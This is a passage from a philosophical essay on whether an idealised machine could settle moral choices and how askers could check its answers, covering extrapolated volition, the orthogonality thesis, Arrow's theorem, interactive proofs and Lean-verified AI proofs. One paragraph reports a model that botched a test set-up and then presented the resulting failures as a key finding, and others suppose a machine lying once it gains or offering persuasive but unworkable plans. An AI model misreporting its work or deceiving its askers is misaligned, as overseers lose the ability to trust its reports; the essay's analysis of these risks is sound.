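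Hunt's other objection concerns the theory that we learn moral truths through emotion. Nobody can feel every emotion at once, because some exclude each other. A person can't feel afraid and safe at the same time, or malicious and compassionate. Hunt argues that feeling them one after another doesn't solve the problem, because some experiences permanently change a person's character, and remembering an emotion is different from having it. The Cosmoscope wouldn't help either. If an ideally sensitive person relived the life of Vlad the Impaler, she would be horrified and would never know what it is like to repent of having enjoyed cruelty. If she instead watched Vlad while remaining herself, she would have feelings about his emotions, not the emotions themselves. Hunt concludes that on this theory no individual, however ideal, could know every moral truth, though a whole community might.

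This depends on there being moral truths that a person can know only while feeling a certain emotion. Hunt accepts that we can usually learn a moral truth from an emotion and then remember it. His examples of truths we can't retain in this way come from religious experiences, drug trips and the moment when someone expects to die, and it is not clear that these reveal moral truths. Nor is there an obvious reason why we couldn't remember the truth about who should get the liver. But if the theory is right, a machine with no emotions could reason perfectly and still be unable to see for itself who should get the liver, so it would have to rely on what people tell it.

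### What we would want if we knew more

Nobody knows which theory of ethics is right, so it would be useful to have a question that a machine could answer without knowing this. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would judge the possible outcomes if we were more intelligent, had better memories and had thought carefully about those outcomes for a very long time. That question is about human minds, and it looks like a question of fact, though a very difficult one.

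Peter Railton had developed a similar idea in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton thinks this is what makes clear fluids good for him. He treats morality as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would work out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI would act on those wishes where they agree.

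The proposal works best when people disagree because they are mistaken about something. Suppose one committee member, Priya, thinks the waiting list is fair and therefore favours Grace, but richer patients actually join the list earlier in their illness. Priya may change her mind once she learns this. Another member, Martin, favours Tom because of the extra years, but may change his mind if he learns how Grace has spent the last three years. But they might both learn everything there is to know and still disagree about how much a long wait should count.

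Nobody has shown that idealised people would converge. If there are moral truths that careful reflection reveals, we should expect at least some convergence. Even if there are no such truths, people share much of their biology, which might lead them to similar conclusions. But a person's final values could depend on the order of their experiences. Priya might end up with different values if she read the utilitarians before spending a year nursing the dying rather than after. Hunt's point that some experiences permanently change a person's character makes this more plausible. If order does matter, the machine would find many possible Priyas, all equally well informed, and some would favour Tom.

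Somebody also has to decide what counts as an improvement. More knowledge seems safe enough, but it is less clear whether the idealised Priya should be more compassionate or less easily upset. If the machine makes her more compassionate, it has already assumed part of the answer. Letting the actual Priya decide what kind of person she would like to become avoids this, but then the result depends on her unimproved judgement.

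Even complete convergence might not show what is right, because we can still ask Moore's question of whether what our better-informed selves would want is good. A realist will say that their agreement is evidence, but that they could all share a bias. A constructivist can say that their agreement makes the answer right. Either way, a machine's report of what the committee would want after a thousand years of thought would be useful, and probably better than the committee's current opinion.

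### Whether knowing the moral truth settles what to do

Now suppose the realists are right and the machine knows every moral truth. It tells the committee that Tom ought to get the liver, and the committee has no doubt that this is true. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, argues that even this leaves the question of what to do open. His own example is about killing one person to save five, but the argument works equally well for the liver:

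1. Tom ought to get the liver.
2. We can define another concept, ought\*, which is like "ought" except that it gives more weight to waiting. Grace ought\* to get the liver.
3. Both statements are true, and knowing them both doesn't tell the committee whether to do what it ought to do or what it ought\* to do.
4. It doesn't help to say that the committee ought to do what it ought to do. That is true, but it also ought\* to do what it ought\* to do.
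5. So knowing the moral facts does not, by itself, settle what to do.

People who believe in many universes of sets can accept that a statement is true in one universe and false in another, and go on studying both. The committee has only one liver to give, so it can't act on conflicting answers about who should get it.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, considers several replies. Williamson, who thinks heaps have exact boundaries, is also a realist about value, and Clarke-Doane agrees with him that there are moral facts. A realist might say that "ought" matches the structure of reality better than "ought\*" does. Clarke-Doane answers with Matti Eklund's example of two communities that use the word "tasty" for different foods. If one community's favourites happened to share a chemical element, its word would pick out a more natural category, but nobody would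 conclude that it had better taste. A realist could also deny that the property ought\* exists. Clarke-Doane replies that the committee would still have to decide whether to act on what it ought to do.

The best reply is that there is no gap. If Martin sincerely concludes that, all things considered, he ought to vote for Tom, he seems to have finished deliberating. If he then asks "but shall I?", we would suspect that he is tempted to do something else or never reached the conclusion. Clarke-Doane thinks this reply helps only expressivists, because deliberation ends with a commitment rather than another piece of knowledge. He seems right that people still have to decide what to do, however many facts they know. It is less clear that ought\* is a serious rival, since nobody has come up with a reason to care about it, and a realist can say that a rational person already has reason to care about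 what she ought to do.

If Clarke-Doane is right, this is still not a counterexample to the claim about an unlimited mind. In *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology*, he concludes that questions about what to do are not questions of fact, so they have no determinate answer that the mind could fail to find. He also denies that every answer is acceptable, because people settle such questions by practical reasoning. He thinks the same argument applies to constructivism, since someone who knows what her own values imply can still wonder whether to act on them.

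### Knowing the right answer without caring about it

A machine could also know what is right and have no interest in doing it. "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," Hume wrote. He argued that anyone who thinks morality binds every rational mind has to prove that knowing it would move every such mind, however much those minds differ in other ways, and he thought nobody could prove this.

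Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand ethics better than any human and answer the committee's question correctly, yet still dismantle the operating theatre to make paperclips from its steel. In 2012 he called the general idea the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis doesn't imply that such a machine is likely, and Bostrom thought it equally possible to build a superintelligence that wanted only to serve humanity.

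Some philosophers object that nobody can truly believe an action is right without being at least slightly motivated to do it. On their view, a machine with no such motivation has no moral beliefs. It could still know what people mean by "right", predict which actions fit that meaning, and use this knowledge to win people's trust. Bostrom can also reply that by "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine could have without any moral beliefs.

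More thinking wouldn't necessarily change the machine's goal. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if your top goal is X, you will not rationally turn yourself into someone who wants Y, because that would make X less likely. He used this to show that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but it applies equally to one that wants to make paperclips. The argument assumes a mind with a single, clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom allowed that humans may not have one. Current AI systems may not have one either, because they acquire their behaviour through training and nobody writes a final goal into them. Reflection might change what such a system cares about, as it sometimes does with people, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that the change would be for the better.

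## Questions that ask for a decision

After the machine has told the hospital committee everything it can about Grace and Tom, someone still has to decide who gets the liver. Judges, parents and voters often have to make decisions like this too, and one long-standing view is that no machine can make them on their behalf, however well it answers questions of fact.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum came to a version of this view after writing ELIZA, an early chatbot, at MIT in the 1960s. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords and turning the user's own sentences into questions. A sentence containing "everybody" could produce the output "Who in particular are you thinking of". People confided in the program sooner than Weizenbaum had expected, and he began to ask which tasks computers should never be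 given.

*Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's entry on the book, deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing takes judgement, which includes non-mathematical things such as emotions. In this sense, a program that gives each liver to the patient with the most points is deciding, and the people who settled how many points a year of waiting should earn were choosing.

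Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might get some of them right. He objected that they would always make them on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". In the longer passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he also argues that we should not *now* give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because we do not *now* know how to make them wise. Only the second objection would disappear if somebody built a wise computer.

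The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a similar distinction in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk about the ideas in his 2019 book. He calls the calculative rationality that computers excel at "reckoning". The University of Toronto summarises what he means by judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A program might calculate exactly what a drug will do to a patient, but a doctor with judgement also cares whether the patient recovers and takes responsibility for the prescription.

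"Machines can't judge" can mean that no program could ever have judgement, that current machines lack it, or that a machine has no right to decide even if its judgement is excellent. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

### Whether a program could have judgement

Weizenbaum thought "judgment" was the wrong word for what computers do, because they apply only logic and can reach only one outcome. This is a poor reason, because a programmer can make the outcome vary by adding random numbers without making the program any wiser. A human judge wouldn't be wiser either for being able to reach a different verdict with exactly the same evidence and state of mind.

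It is more plausible that judgement draws on feelings and experience that nobody can write down as rules. But AI systems already learn from examples, so a program can follow rules that nobody has written down. If physics allows a computer to simulate a brain, a program could also give the same verdicts as the wisest judge who ever lived by simulating her brain. Nobody has proved that this is possible, though no known process in the brain rules it out.

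The simulated judge might feel nothing, and on Smith's definition she would then have no judgement, because she wouldn't care about anyone in the courtroom. That may be a good reason not to call her a judge, but it is no reason to think her verdicts would be wrong, unless Hunt's emotional theory is true and seeing some moral truths requires the right feelings.

Smith's own prediction is more limited. In a sentence that Conversational Leadership quotes from his book, he denies that deep learning, or any proposal "yet advanced" for a later wave of AI, will lead to genuine intelligence. This claim covers methods known in 2019, so it leaves open what an unlimited machine could do.

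### Whether present machines have it

Smith (2019) held in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems could learn and win sophisticated games but lacked judgement. AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics. Smith could count this as reckoning rather than judgement, but mathematicians have usually thought that choosing a promising approach to a hard problem takes judgement.

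Better evidence comes from work where nobody can check the result mechanically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six AI models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, when a good researcher would have suspected the set-up.

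These results are decent evidence that present machines lack part of judgement. They don't show that no program could have it, and Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The results are also irrelevant to who has the right to decide. A model that picked out every key finding would not gain the authority to choose what Epoch AI publishes by doing so.

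It is also unclear how much Smith's standard should affect the way people use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) argues that his idea of judgement is highly idealised and gives less clear guidance on when to deploy AI than he suggests. A doctor at the end of a night shift may also fall short of that ideal, so a hospital deciding whether to use AI has to compare it with the doctor it would otherwise rely on.

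### Who has the standing to decide

Suppose a retired lawyer watches a trial from the public seats and works out the right sentence before the judge does. She still can't send anyone to prison, because she lacks *standing*, the authority to make a decision that counts. More intelligence would not give standing to her or to a machine. But she does know what the sentence should be, so lacking standing is different from lacking knowledge.

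People can often give someone or something else the standing to decide. Two companies can agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, and football captains let a coin settle who kicks off, although a coin has no judgement. A parliament could give a machine the legal power to sentence offenders.

Weizenbaum thought the machine shouldn't make such decisions. In 1972, as Berry recounts, he warned that no human would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says", and that nobody would have a basis for challenging it. This is a serious danger, but it depends on how people set up the system. The law could require the machine to give reasons, allow appeals to a human court, and hold a named official responsible for each sentence the machine passes. Weizenbaum could reply that officials would soon sign whatever the machine produced.

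Berry suggests that we think of tasks society considers inappropriate for computers as ethically "uncomputable", even if a computer could do them. The word is likely to mislead, because a parliament that bans machine judges can later lift the ban, whereas no law can make it possible for a program to solve the halting problem.

Some decisions can't be delegated. If Leila has hurt Sam, only Sam can forgive her. A machine that knew Sam well enough might correctly predict that he will forgive her on Thursday, but she isn't forgiven until he does it, and the machine can't do it for him. Consenting to an operation and promising to marry someone are similar. The machine can answer "Will Sam forgive me?" because that question asks for a fact, but when Leila asks Sam "Will you forgive me?", she is asking him to do something.

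### When neither option is better

Other decisions are difficult because the reasons don't favour any option. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that more information wouldn't always help. Her main argument, known as the *small-improvement argument*, can start with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie:

1. You try both, and neither tastes better to you than the other.
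2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
3. The pie with cream still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would be tastier than the sorbet. By steps 2 and 3, the pie with cream is a counterexample, so they are not equally tasty.
5. So the plain pie is not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equally good.

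Chang thinks the same often holds for careers. A slightly higher salary in law usually won't settle the matter for someone who can't choose between law and philosophy, though it would if the two were exactly equal.

Many philosophers, including Joseph Raz, call such options *incomparable*. Chang thinks we can compare them, but that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. They are very different in kind but roughly in the same range overall. She argues that if they were incomparable, a person could not use reasons to choose between them, yet people seem able to choose a career rationally.

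In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang gives another argument for comparability. Mozart was clearly more creative than a dreadful painter, and a series of slightly better painters could connect that painter to Michelangelo. If a small improvement never makes two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument does seem very similar to removing grains from a heap one at a time, so it needs an independent reason to accept the premise about small improvements.

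A sceptic can also object to the small-improvement argument by saying that one option may be slightly better even though we can't tell. If so, an unlimited mind could tell us which. Chang replies that your own judgement settles, within a margin of error, which dessert tastes better to you. For careers, she argues that we can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither is better. That may be all a person needs when choosing, but a far more discriminating mind might still find a difference, so her argument is less convincing about careers than about desserts.

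If two careers really are on a par, the machine should report that. Chang thinks the person can then create a new reason by committing to some feature of one of them. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Another person with the same options might commit to the financial security of law. Chang thinks it is also rational to drift into a career without committing, and says that many law students have done so.

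Chang allows a commitment to decide a choice only when the other reasons are on a par, so people can't use commitments to justify anything they like. Nobody can make a saucer of mud the better dessert by committing to it. But when someone's other reasons for excitement and security are on a par, they don't explain why she should commit to one instead of the other, so the commitment looks as arbitrary as tossing a coin. Chang answers that these commitments help to make us who we are. That explains why people want to make them for themselves, even if it doesn't make them any less arbitrary.

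On Chang's view, the machine can't find out in advance which career the person has most reason to choose, because there is no such career until she commits. It might predict what she will commit to, but the prediction doesn't create the reason. A commitment by the machine wouldn't help either, since it would at most give the machine a reason.

### What a group wants

A group can lack a best option even if each of its members has one. Suppose a donor gives the hospital enough money for an ambulance, some extra beds or a scanner, and the three committee members rank them as follows:

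| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Ambulance | Beds | Scanner |
| Martin | Beds | Scanner | Ambulance |
| Sofia | Scanner | Ambulance | Beds |

Priya and Sofia prefer the ambulance to the beds. Priya and Martin prefer the beds to the scanner. Martin and Sofia prefer the scanner to the ambulance. Whatever the committee buys, two of its three members would have preferred something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

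If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between the ambulance and the beds, the ambulance wins but then loses to the scanner. Starting with the beds and the scanner leads to the ambulance, and starting with the scanner and the ambulance leads to the beds. A chair who knows how everyone will vote can therefore get any of the three by choosing the order.

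Cycles aren't inevitable. Three voters who rank three options at random produce a cycle only one time in 18. No cycle can occur if the committee is choosing how much to spend and each member prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. The middle member's ideal then beats every other amount, and a machine could report it as the amount a majority prefers.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. His theorem, in its usual modern form, is about rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings into a single group ranking without cycles. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

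- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce cycles. Giving points for first, second and third place avoids cycles but breaks the second condition, because voters who change their minds about the scanner can change whether the ambulance finishes ahead of the beds.

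Better computers don't help, because Arrow's theorem covers every possible rule, including any that only an oracle machine could follow. A perfect calculator could still report every member's ranking, the result of every possible vote and what each voting rule would select. It could also predict how the rankings would change if everyone knew the facts, and those changes might remove the cycle. If "what the group wants" means the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, it could correctly answer that there isn't one. But it can't deduce a group ranking from the individual rankings until somebody chooses a rule.

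The machine could ask for more than rankings. Say the members score each option out of 10:

| | Ambulance | Beds | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Martin | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Sofia | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Arrow's theorem no longer applies, because the scores contain information about how strongly people feel. The ambulance has the highest total, but the beds are best if the aim is to leave no member very unhappy. Adding the scores also assumes that Priya's 10 means as much as Sofia's. A machine that understood both their minds might check this, but it would still need a reason to judge the options by their total rather than by their lowest score.

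If there are moral truths about fairness, one of them might supply that reason. Otherwise the committee has to choose a rule, much as Carnap thought people choose a framework. It could vote on the rules, but with three to choose from, that vote could also produce a cycle.

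## Whether the asker could check the answer

Whichever rule the committee chooses, it relies on the machine for facts such as how long each patient would live, and must decide whether to believe them. The machine could be mistaken or dishonest, and the committee members can't repeat its reasoning. But people can check some answers they could never have found for themselves.

### Answers that come with evidence

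Aaronson's *The NP genie* (2018) imagines a mind that gives only answers of this kind. The genie may answer a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which any competent person can then examine to see the answer without trusting the genie. Aaronson borrows the name from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

This rule still allows many questions that people care about. The genie could say where the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 lies, and a ship could search there. It could sketch a proof for experts to complete, or name a drug for doctors to test in a trial.

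Other questions have definite answers that the asker couldn't check. If all the accessible evidence about who wrote an unsigned letter burned a century ago, the genie might know the writer but would have no evidence to show the asker. The location of the Ark of the Covenant, one of Aaronson's own examples, may be another such question. A reader asked how anyone who dug up the remains could verify that they were the Ark's.

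Aaronson adds that if the genie provides no evidence, we learn that there is none. This holds only if we trust the genie to produce any evidence that exists. The puzzle with 400 switches has the same asymmetry. If some setting satisfies every rule, the genie can give it to us and we can check it against the rules. If no setting does, the obvious proof lists all 2^400 settings with a rule that each one breaks, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every such puzzle.

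### Questioning the machine

Sometimes an asker can check a "no" by questioning the machine. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\* = RE*, describe a standard example about networks of dots joined by lines. Two networks are really the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. The machine can prove that they are the same by giving the relabelling. If they are different, there may be no short written proof, but the asker can do this:

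1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. She shuffles the labels on its dots and shows the machine the result.
3. The machine names the network it came from.
4. She repeats this with new tosses and shuffles, for 20 rounds in all.

Suppose one network is a ring of six dots and the other is two separate triangles. The machine can trace the lines in a shuffled copy and always tell which network it came from. But if both networks are rings of six, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an unlimited mind can only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

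The test also works for networks too large for the asker to compare herself. The coin toss must stay secret, because a machine that saw the coin would pass every time. The test shows her that the networks differ, but not how they differ.

In 1990 Lance Fortnow and three colleagues found a way to check that a switch puzzle has no solution. They write "on" as 1 and "off" as 0 and turn each rule into a formula. For example, "A on or B off or C on" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *c*), which is 1 if the setting satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the formulas for all the rules gives a polynomial that is 1 for every solution and 0 for every other setting. Its sum over all 2^400 settings is therefore the number of solutions, which the machine claims is 0. The asker can't do this sum, but she can test the claim one switch at a time:

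1. The machine gives her a polynomial in *a* alone, which it claims is the sum over all the other switches.
2. She checks that its values for *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. She replaces *a* with a random number, which produces a new claim about a sum over 399 switches.
4. After 400 rounds there is nothing left to sum, and she calculates the last value herself.

If the original claim is false, the machine can pass step 2 only by giving a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few values, so her random number almost certainly leaves the machine with another false claim. The last step then shows that this claim is false. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number of more than 120 digits, as a clock wraps around at 12, so the chance of missing a false claim is far below one in 10^100.

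Adi Shamir extended this method the same year to prove a result known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers an asker can check in polynomial time by questioning an all-powerful machine. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the problem of whether White can force a win within *n*² moves on a chessboard with *n* rows. A written proof of a forced win might have to cover a vast number of replies by Black, but the asker can check the answer in a fairly short conversation with the machine.

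The machine may have to calculate sums with 2^400 terms. A physically bounded machine might be unable to do that, even if it had solved the puzzle in some cleverer way.

### Two machines in separate rooms

Detectives question suspects separately because two people find it hard to keep a false story consistent. Ji and colleagues show how this works with machines. Suppose two machines claim that they can divide the dots of a network into two groups so that at least 90 per cent of the lines run between the groups. The asker picks a line at random and shows each machine one end of it, also chosen at random. Each machine must say which group its dot is in. Their answers should match if they were shown the same dot and differ if they were shown different ones.

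If the claim is true, the machines can pass at least 95 per cent of the time. If no division puts more than 60 per cent of the lines between groups, they pass at most 90 per cent of the time, whatever they agreed beforehand. The asker can tell these cases apart by repeating the test, without seeing the whole division.

Machines that share quantum entanglement can coordinate their answers better than any advance plan allows, although they can't use it to send messages. This lets the asker set them harder tests, though it might also help them cheat. Ji and colleagues proved that two all-powerful machines that share entanglement can convince a limited asker that a program stops, if it does. They call this result MIP\* = RE, where RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers some program can confirm in a finite time.

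The asker first turns the program's text into the rules of a question-and-answer game, which she can do quickly. If the program stops, the machines have a strategy that always wins. If it never stops, no strategy wins more than half the time, so the machines would win 20 games in a row at most about once in a million attempts.

Ji and colleagues build the game from games that test whether a program stops within *n* steps. They found a way to compress these games so that one of about the same size tests 2ⁿ steps. Compressing again gives 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, and so on. They then use a self-referring trick, similar to the one in `contrary`, to obtain a single game that covers any number of steps.

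In principle, this game could show that the record-holding six-state machine stops, although no physical computer could run that machine to the end. But Lin (2025) notes in *MIPco = coRE* that the entanglement the machines need in this construction grows with the program's running time. No physical machines could share enough entanglement to show that the record holder stops.

There can't be a similar game that works for every program that runs forever. If there were, we could solve the halting problem by running a program *p* while searching through the possible strategies for the two machines, using larger and larger entangled systems and finer and finer measurements. Eventually we would either see *p* stop or find a strategy that wins more than half the time, which would show that *p* never stops. For the same reason, written proofs can't cover every program that runs forever, because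 a program can search through those too. People can still prove that particular programs never stop, as they did for the five-state machines.

Lin shows that this limit depends on how we describe entanglement. In the usual description, each machine has its own part of a quantum system. A more general description lets both machines measure one shared system, as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. The machines can then prove that a program never stops but not, in general, that it stops, which is the reverse of the earlier result. The search no longer works because some winning strategies need infinite systems that no finite system can closely imitate. It is unclear whether nature allows such strategies. Ji and colleagues found a game that could in theory test this, but Lin estimates the size of its question and answer sets at around 10²⁰, far too large for an experiment.

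### What a machine-checked proof gives the asker

To verify the AI proofs of 2026, mathematicians have relied mostly on formal proofs, which a computer can check. Human checking is slow and can miss errors. The proof of Fermat's last theorem that Andrew Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error, and the corrected 129-page version took months to verify. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, reports that Claude has produced a formal proof of the theorem.

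Lean checks a proof the same way however clever or honest its author was. The asker doesn't have to trust Claude, but she does have to trust Lean and know which statement it checked. If a definition doesn't mean what its name suggests, Lean has verified a different theorem from the one she expects. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends tests for AI-written code and mentions that Lean itself has had a soundness bug. Even so, Lean code is valuable evidence for a result. About 45 per cent of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. A sign error led to the retraction of three of the papers, all of which lacked it.

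The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't *know* OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they use. In *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), Nesterov writes that, as far as he knows, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly follow Hilbert's definition, so readers have always had to take some steps on trust.

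Lean is easier to trust than the mind that found the proof, because it applies the same rules to every proof and people can test it on theorems they already understand. An asker can therefore have excellent reason to believe an answer from a mind far beyond her own.

### Correct answers that nobody understands

She may still not understand why the answer is right. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies are mass-producing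 true-or-false verdicts too quickly for this to happen.

A "yes" with a checked proof would completely answer whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but might do little to explain *why* it is true. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that even people who only want useful answers need understanding, because without it they can't work out what they need to know. A non-mathematician will probably not ask the question that would help most. She could ask the machine what to ask, but she would then need some way to judge its suggestion.

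Cohn finds that AI proofs are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, even when correct. An unlimited machine could presumably explain its proofs much better. But he thinks nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing an explanation, so the asker would still have to do a lot of work herself. Some proofs might also be too long for any human to grasp.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. This is a fair point about individuals, but human authors presumably understood each part of that proof when they wrote it. A machine could produce a proof that no human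 has understood any part of.

### Answers the asker has to take on trust

For many other questions, the asker can't check the answer when she needs it. One reader of Aaronson's post wanted the next 83 sets of winning lottery numbers. Another asked what evidence could convince anyone before the draw, and the first replied that you could buy the tickets and wait. That works for lottery tickets, which are cheap, but a government has to decide whether to evacuate a city before it knows whether the machine's earthquake forecast is right. Some forecasts can never be checked. If Tom gets the liver, nobody will find out whether Grace would have lived another 12 years with it.

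If the machine has accurately forecast survival after 10,000 transplants, the committee has good reason to rely on its estimates for Grace and Tom. But that record is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, and a dishonest machine could forecast accurately for years until it could gain by lying.

Plans raise a similar problem. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, another of Aaronson's readers, pointed out that the plans that sound good to humans are not always the ones that would solve climate change. A genie that only has to convince us might pick a plan that sounds good but wouldn't work. He suggested also asking whether any argument would convince us that the plan is a really bad idea. This would catch some bad plans, but people would still have to judge the arguments.

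The mathematician Najib Idrissi uses a similar method with current AI models. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't accept an argument just because the models agree, since different models can make the same mistakes.

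Moral advice is the hardest to check. Another suggestion was to ask the genie which ideas about value people would reach after careful reflection, and to test the answer by whether philosophically thoughtful people find it convincing. This test is reasonable if constructivists are right, because Martin can consider for himself whether the machine's conclusion follows from what he values. But if moral realists are right, a machine that understood thoughtful people well enough could convince them of something false.

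A committee that follows the machine's moral advice against its own judgement is therefore trusting the machine, as a patient trusts a surgeon. But the patient can ask how many of the surgeon's previous patients recovered, while the committee has no agreed list of correct answers to hard moral questions to check the machine's answers against.
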